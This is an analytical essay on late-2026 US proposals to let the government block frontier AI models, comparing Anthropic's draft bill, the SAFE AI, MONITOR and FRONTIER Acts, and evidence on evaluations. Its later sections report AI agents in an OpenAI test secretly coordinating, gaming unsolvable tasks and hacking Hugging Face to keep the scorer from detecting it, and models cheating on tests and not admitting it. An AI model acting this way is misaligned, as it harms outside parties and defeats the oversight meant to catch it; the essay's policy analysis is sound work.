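The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and the court could halt the model for 45 days.

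Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

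| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Any of four violations, including an inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
| Risks that count | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |
| Who decides | The agency or a court, as legislators choose | A federal court |
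| Effect of an evaluator's finding of serious risk | A violation that allows the agency to seek a remedy | The department must still make a separate case |
| Evaluators | Standards and perhaps licences; no financial interest in the developer | Self-certified and registered; the developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws | Congress should override them narrowly, and only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

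The biggest change is that in October a blocking order required an imminent danger. In June, a significant risk was enough in an ordinary case, and an imminent catastrophe was a reason to let the agency act before a court had ruled.

The draft is stronger in some places. Hashim, a critic, praises its rules on companies' security and its provisions on containment failures and automated research. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would also have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

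### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates were furious about the draft, and Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry". Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a long post. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes the post in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

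Cimino correctly said that the casualty and damage figures came straight from California law, but California uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and write about. It also requires only a "material" risk, not an imminent one. A threshold that is reasonable for paperwork may be much too high for an emergency order. According to Huxiu's article, no publicly disclosed AI incident has ever met the draft's conditions. A blocking power should work before a catastrophe, so this isn't decisive. But it is hard to see how Commerce could have persuaded a judge to act even after OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, an incident Mowshowitz also brings up. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

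The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the numbers. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen may need months in a laboratory before anyone is in danger. A judge could reasonably find that the risk was not imminent on the day of the model's release, and by the time it was, an order against the model would probably be useless. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects details like this one, along with the burden of proof and who may bring a case, to determine whether the bill succeeds.

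Cimino defended the court procedure by comparing it with workplace safety and chemical hazards, where the law also provides for urgent action. Because the power to halt a model is substantial, he wanted a meaningful standard, but not one "so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are a poor comparison, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

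Workplace law is broader than Anthropic's critics or its lobbyist suggest, because it also covers dangers that ordinary enforcement would be too slow to remove. Under that test, a judge might act on a pathogen that was still months away, since no ordinary procedure can recall a published model. The provisional measures in Anthropic's June framework, which resemble the EPA's emergency orders, were also a reasonable compromise on speed.

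Sources also disagree about whether the draft would limit the government's other powers. Stanciuc says that under the draft, no other agency or official could suspend a model. Huxiu's article connects this clause to Anthropic's earlier fight with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons. But Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, Commerce could still do to another model what it did to Fable 5, and the draft would give Anthropic less protection than its critics assume.

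Charlie Bullock, who led the 2024 survey of existing federal powers, predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned about the same thing in June, so it is odd that the draft left out Anthropic's own remedies. This weakness would also affect the blocking power because, as Mowshowitz points out, an evaluator chosen by the company may be the government's only source of information from inside it. Hashim notes that only Congress could fix the problem, since the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

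The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino conceded the most on this point. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut down their models.

Some critics objected to Anthropic writing the bill at all. Neely credited the company with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warned that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can meet. Huxiu's article adds that Anthropic already has the staff and procedures that the rules would require, while a later rival would have to pay for them all at once. Huxiu's objection is fairly weak, because a rival would face the rules only once it was earning or spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

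Cimino said that lawmakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Companies often supply such drafts. But the framework had offered Congress a range of options, and Anthropic's draft was at or beyond the cautious end of that range on blocking models, evaluators and state law. Hashim attributes this to how the government treated Anthropic that summer. Anthropic had just lost its best models for 18 days, so it had an obvious reason to want a judge involved.

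### Amodei's November principles

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined principles for a federal law. It said the government should be able to block the commercial release, training or internal use of frontier models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". That passage, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), does not include the word "imminent". Under the proposal, a well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

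Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, an arrangement Anthropic has begun to try. Amodei now wants federal rules to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused.

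These principles go further than the June framework and much further than the October draft, but Amodei called them an early outline. As the October draft shows, an outline can change a lot when it becomes a bill.

Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should have this power. He doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing AI risk is still too poor. Anthropic's June plan left these judgements to developers and evaluators and let officials act on the results. The judgements would be no less contested, so much would depend on who chose the evaluators and who paid them.

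## The bills before Congress in late 2026

Two proposals that would let the government stop the release of a frontier model appeared in Congress the week Amodei published his principles. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a statement from Beyer carried by Targeted News Service. Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

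*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes these two and the FRONTIER Act as the three serious bills on frontier AI. Democratic representative Lori Trahan has rewritten the FRONTIER Act since July. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

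### Earlier bills

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would create a programme in the Energy Department to test models trained with very large amounts of computing. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, the programme would run standardised tests, some of them classified, have experts attack the models, and report on dangers such as loss of control. A developer that deployed a model without meeting its obligations would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would mainly have to submit their models for testing, so the bill is closer to a testing requirement than to a licence that officials can refuse.

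The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released in June. Seven weeks later, they introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill (*Congress moves at tech pace*). That bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties and set heavier duties for bigger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

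*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, sets out the duties the bill would impose. Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time it deployed the model, and would report serious safety incidents to an under secretary. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. The under secretary would license independent verification organisations to examine the very largest developers. The penalty for a violation could reach $1 million for each day it lasted, whereas New York's law caps the total penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

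According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and let the under secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. This is backwards, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. The same critique predicted that the office running the scheme would be "unprepared" and "underpowered".

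After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July, Democratic representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and pushed for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or shut down a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of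 up to $2 million a day for a company that lacks the switch and up to $20 million a day for one that defies an order.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. A shutdown order would do little about a model with public weights or one that had copied itself to somebody else's computers.

In September, Senate Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a Senate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions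 in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

The timing seemed good because several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly voiced fears about their own products. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". The negotiators had published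 no text by mid-September, and Hashim and colleagues do not count the Senate draft among the serious proposals of December.

### The dispute over state laws

Until the autumn, most of the leading proposals for federal oversight included preemption, which displaces state laws on the same subject. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper thought the draft could displace the state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

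Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the bill in July, but it would still override state safeguards. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, Democratic cosponsor Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the preemption and to the lack of anywhere for whistleblowers to report violations.

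The argument that state laws create a burdensome patchwork is weak for the frontier laws that states have passed. California, New York and Illinois require much the same frameworks and reports from the same few companies. Their differences, such as the deadlines for reporting an incident, are only a nuisance for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer could meet the strictest deadline everywhere.

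The argument for overriding state laws would be stronger if states began to block models themselves. A company might then win federal approval for a model that California blocks, and because most AI services run nationally, one state could in practice decide for the whole country. Congress could prevent this by overriding only state decisions on whether a model may be released, leaving state rules on disclosure and audits in place.

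On 16 September, during the Senate talks, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. ARI published the letter (2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which work on catastrophic risks from AI, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

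They made three demands, and called them the minimum for any federal law:

- The government, and not the companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine models before deployment, both external and internal.
- Federal law should set a floor that states can build on.

On the last point, they warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They did not ask for a blocking power by name in the letter, although the Senate negotiators were already discussing one, and seem to have worried more about a law that gave officials a dramatic power without standards for using it and eliminated the state laws in return.

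Opponents of overriding state AI laws largely prevailed. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Even Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

### MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE

Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He wanted the law to require "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company.

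Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is a fair description of who decides, but under a statute a developer could contest the decision. The MONITOR Act's main gap is that it does not cover internal use. The Hugging Face hack was carried out partly by a model that OpenAI had not released, so a requirement for approval before release would not have applied to that model.

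Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent verification organisations and let the government block a dangerous model. Unlike the MONITOR Act, it would not require approval before release. It contains no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

Without standards in the bill, officials would have to decide what counts as too dangerous each time they considered an order, usually in a hurry and against a company with a launch date. The developer could not have known the answer in advance, and would certainly argue this in court. There is still a reasonable case for leaving standards out, since tests for AI become outdated quickly and a bad standard written into law might be hard to remove. The revised bill meets the coalition's demand on state law but not its first demand, for government standards, which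 its letter had treated as a minimum.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described the bill's emergency power as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger".

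The other two bills rely on private evaluators, who may compete to please developers, as Bullock warned about Anthropic's draft. A government evaluator would have less reason to please them, though one who hopes to work for the company later may have some. Finding enough evaluators is the harder problem. The European Commission's AI Office is already short of safety staff, even though it does not keep evaluators inside each company.

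The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's systems during a test, the victim could seek damages from the developer even if no regulator had noticed a problem. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful about risks officials have not thought of. It works badly for the largest disasters because no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

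The most novel part of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to building frontier models, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that it could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors with little human involvement. They call the draft the first bill to address such research directly.

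Limits on inputs would be much easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. An inspector can check how many chips a company used. To judge whether a model improved too fast, CAISI would need an agreed measure of capability, and different tests often rank the same models differently.

The biggest problem with the draft SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later, and several generations of models could appear before the bill's standards applied to any of them. Some delay is unavoidable, since the government would have to write standards and hire evaluators. The European Union took two years after its AI Act entered into force to begin enforcing it against general-purpose models.

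The table compares the three proposals, mostly as Hashim and colleagues describe them. A dash marks a point that their comparison does not address.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Covered models | Advanced models, before release | Frontier models; the July bill set the line at 10^26 FLOP | Frontier models, whether released or used internally |
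| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Trigger for stopping a model | No approval, no release | The government finds the model dangerous | The model misses federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous; separate emergency orders |
| Decision-maker | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary; CAISI for limits on growth |
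| Court review | General administrative law, unless the bill sets its own route | General administrative law, unless the bill sets its own route | The same; sponsors promise "due process" |
| Penalties | — | —; the July bill allowed up to $1 million per violation per day | Civil penalties, plus liability to third parties |
| Start date | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
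| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

### An invented case

Suppose each of the three proposals were fully in force in a separate version of the same country. A developer plans to release a new model on 15 May. On 1 May, an evaluator reports that the model can guide a person with little training through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The developer disagrees, saying its filters block nearly all such requests, and wants to keep its launch date.

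Under the MONITOR Act, the release would be illegal on 15 May if the regulator had not yet approved the model, so the regulator could stop the launch by doing nothing, whether or not anyone had read the evaluator's report properly. If it had approved the model in April, it would have to withdraw the approval to stop the launch. General administrative law normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before withdrawing a licence, with an exception where public health or safety requires faster action. Officials could probably act within a day or two.

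Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the launch would go ahead unless the government blocked it within two weeks. Officials would need to hear about the report promptly, find biologists who could assess it and write an order with reasons that a judge would accept. They would have no federal standard to measure the model against. Two weeks is enough if the officials agree. But if they waited for better data, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, and the developer published the model's weights on 15 May, they would lose their only chance to block the launch.

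The SAFE AI Act would probably expose the problem earlier. The evaluator would be a government employee inside the company and would have tested the model before the developer's own staff began using it, perhaps months before the launch. If the evaluator still found the problem only on 1 May, the Commerce Secretary could hear about it that day and refuse the release because the model failed the federal standard for biological risk, assuming the government had written one.

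The outcome changes if the finding comes in the first 18 months after the SAFE AI Act passes, because the Secretary would then have only the emergency power. If the final text follows Jacobs' description and requires an "immediate" danger, the developer could argue that the danger isn't immediate because nobody would have a finished virus for months. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft creates the same problem. Congress could fix this by adding a clause that counts a danger as immediate if nobody could reverse the release later.

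The developer's appeal would be similar in each case unless the statute created a special procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, a company can ask a federal court to overturn a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers, and to suspend it while the case is pending. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess an agency on a scientific question, and few would want to allow the release of a model that a qualified evaluator had linked to pandemic risk. The developer would have a better chance if officials had ignored evidence about its filters or had approved a competitor's model with the same abilities.

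An appeal would be least useful when the regulator simply failed to decide. A company waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act could sue over unreasonable delay, but the case could easily take longer than the delay itself. A statutory deadline would help, with an automatic decision if the regulator missed it. Congress would have to choose whether that decision was approval or denial.

Even so, any of these laws would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review.

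### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit the most advanced AI rather than license it, so a developer could not avoid the ban by passing a test. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, published on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits.

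The bill needs the precursor list because waiting until a superintelligent system exists to ban it would be unsafe. The list is also the easiest part of the bill to attack. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach models people already use. Traits common enough to give early warning may well be present in current models, but limiting the list to rarer traits may delay the warning. Licensing avoids a fixed list by letting officials judge each model, but it requires trusting those officials.

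In November, according to the same article, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, an agency that answers to the president, decide whether to impose roughly the same limit, but Casar wants Congress to prohibit the practice outright.

### What changes in January

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before that date, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft on which its sponsors are seeking comments. The December texts are best read as opening positions for the next Congress.

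Democrats will control Congress from January and will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cruz will therefore no longer be able to cancel a committee session on AI as he did before the August recess. The top Democrat on his committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks in October, and on the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Solender reported that Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan House select committee on AI.

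The change also makes preemption less likely, because Republican leaders, who had insisted on it in the Senate talks, will have less control over what comes to a vote. They will keep some influence, since most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Some Republicans may again ask for preemption in return for their votes, and a Democrat who badly wants a blocking power might agree.

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Moran has argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Moran's own bill is narrower than any of the three, and its emergency orders may be the easiest part of this agenda to pass.

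Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. His administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Trump has little reason to want the MONITOR Act, because he already has much of the practical control it would give him, without the paperwork it would require. The SAFE AI Act would offer him even less, because if he signed it in July 2027, most of its powers would begin in January 2029, the month he leaves office.

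## Would a power to block releases reduce catastrophic risk?

The safety case for a power to block AI models has four premises:

- Outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a developer does not bear the full cost of its own mistakes.
- Nobody can undo some releases.
- A company that waits while its rivals go ahead loses business to them.
- Companies that agree to wait together may face antitrust suits.

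If all four are true, neither self-interest nor cooperation between companies will reliably prevent a dangerous release, so government action is the remaining option. The argument doesn't show that officials would judge models well, or that a release is the right moment to step in.

### Why companies might not wait

Outsiders would clearly suffer. Hugging Face had no part in the tests that led OpenAI's agents to attack it in July 2026, and no court could make a developer pay for a pandemic. Publishing a model's weights is just as clearly irreversible, and so is sharing dangerous knowledge, since withdrawing a model does not take back a pathogen design it has already given someone.

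The premise about competition needs more support. Perez recounts that in July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators and coordinate checkpoints as their models became more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay the same day. Companies that felt free to slow down alone would have had less reason to ask for coordination.

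But some companies had already slowed down on their own. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that Anthropic had also reported slowing its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. These decisions weaken the premise without refuting it. OpenAI slowed down after its own agents had attacked another company, when carrying on as before would also have hurt OpenAI. A company that slows down for some weeks also gives up much less than one that keeps a finished model off the market for a year.

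On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

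American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but a company may slow down on its own. Endorsing a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may fail. A detailed pact to delay models would be much easier to challenge, and it might be illegal even if the companies had good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

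A blocking power avoids this problem because companies that obey the same government order have not made an agreement with each other. They can also generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. An antitrust waiver would be a milder remedy, but most experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance or a waiver would let willing companies coordinate, but neither would bind a company that refused to join, and one refusal could be enough to make the others give up.

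### What has stopped harmful AI so far

Perez studied whether anyone stops AI systems once they start causing harm. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

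Nothing stopped the system in 972 of those incidents, or about 80 percent. In one, a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Technical cutoffs inside the system stopped only 32 of the other 241. The rest stopped because a company withdrew them, an agency or court ordered it, or a platform or cloud provider cut them off.

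The models classified none of the 972 cases as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either the legal authority to require a stop or the technology to carry it out was missing.

| Type of harm | Cases with a missing element | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 128 (92%) | 11 (8%) |
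| Societal | 143 | 129 (90%) | 14 (10%) |
| Informational | 286 | 236 (83%) | 50 (17%) |
| Physical | 64 | 13 (20%) | 51 (80%) |

Authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases, which supports creating new legal powers. But most of those cases involved harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, which a law on frontier models would mostly not cover. Systems that act on their own over several steps are closer to what worries supporters of a blocking power. In 30 of the 35 cases involving such systems, the technology to stop them in time was missing, so even an official with full authority could not have done it. Refusing a release is technically much easier, because the developer only has to keep the model where it is.

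The study has other weaknesses as a guide to catastrophic risk. The database includes only reported incidents, so it may miss quick stops that prevented any harm. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 cases, mostly hard ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The large share of legal gaps depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although nobody can reliably screen for such content in advance either. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, so the data provide little evidence about the case that safety researchers fear most.

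Perez also surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems. They are the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, one from Vietnam and one from California. Most provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but Perez doubts that a power held by so many agencies would work in an emergency. Only the European Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model applies to general-purpose models themselves.

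The survey understates what governments can do because it leaves out laws that were not written for AI. The Commerce Department used one such law to stop Fable 5. Still, these laws are a poor substitute for laws written for AI, since they rarely specify what evidence about a model justifies a halt or how the halt can be lifted.

### Tests may miss dangerous models

The value of an order to block a model depends on the evidence behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly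 because the models were not capable enough to do that much damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

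METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages, but did neither. The main finding is still worrying, because reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities will not hold as models improve. If a later model can do serious damage, evaluators will need good evidence about how it is likely to behave, and METR did not find that evidence in the report.

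In November, with far more access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether AI had doubled the company's pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began speeding up the work. Anthropic treats such a doubling as a warning sign and had said in August that it had not happened, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public cannot easily judge who was right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

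Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and says such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Perez notes a July report by Britain's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat and that none reliably admitted it. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on a company's alignment tests has merely learned in training to game them.

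Some of the best evidence about a model's risks is available only after release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it based its confidence partly on the weeks the public had already spent using the model without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence. The evidence was also incomplete, because nobody had yet noticed that an early version of the model had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a test in January.

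Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes requiring government approval before release. He argues that a language model, unlike a drug with fixed chemistry and limited risks, can behave in unforeseen ways across an almost infinite range of uses. In his view, if developers cannot eliminate their own models' errors, officials cannot certify that a model is safe, and a certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security" (Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*).

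This is a strong argument against treating approval as proof of safety, but a weaker one against blocking models that fail. If a regulator misses a dangerous model, the public is roughly as safe as it would have been without the law, unless people drop their own precautions because the model was approved. The regulator may still catch other dangerous models. It is also much easier to test whether a model can break into a computer than whether it would, although the Institute for Security and Technology warns that even tests for hacking and biological weapons have no agreed method yet.

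A statute could also improve the evidence. SE Gyges points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority the evaluator METR has over it. Congress could give evaluators a right to see a company's data and report to officials without the company's consent. That would not fix the science of evaluation, but evaluators would at least have all the evidence that exists.

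### The danger may come before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment was supposed to isolate them from the internet, and the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 1,200 agents, which were not meant to communicate with each other, found a way to do so and exchanged about 70,000 messages.

Some of the test's tasks were so hard that their creators thought they might be impossible. The agents quickly found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could keep it from detecting this. This account comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and the METR and Redwood Research investigation she describes.

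The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing who was responsible and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a Hugging Face customer, whether the intruders had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly a day later. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

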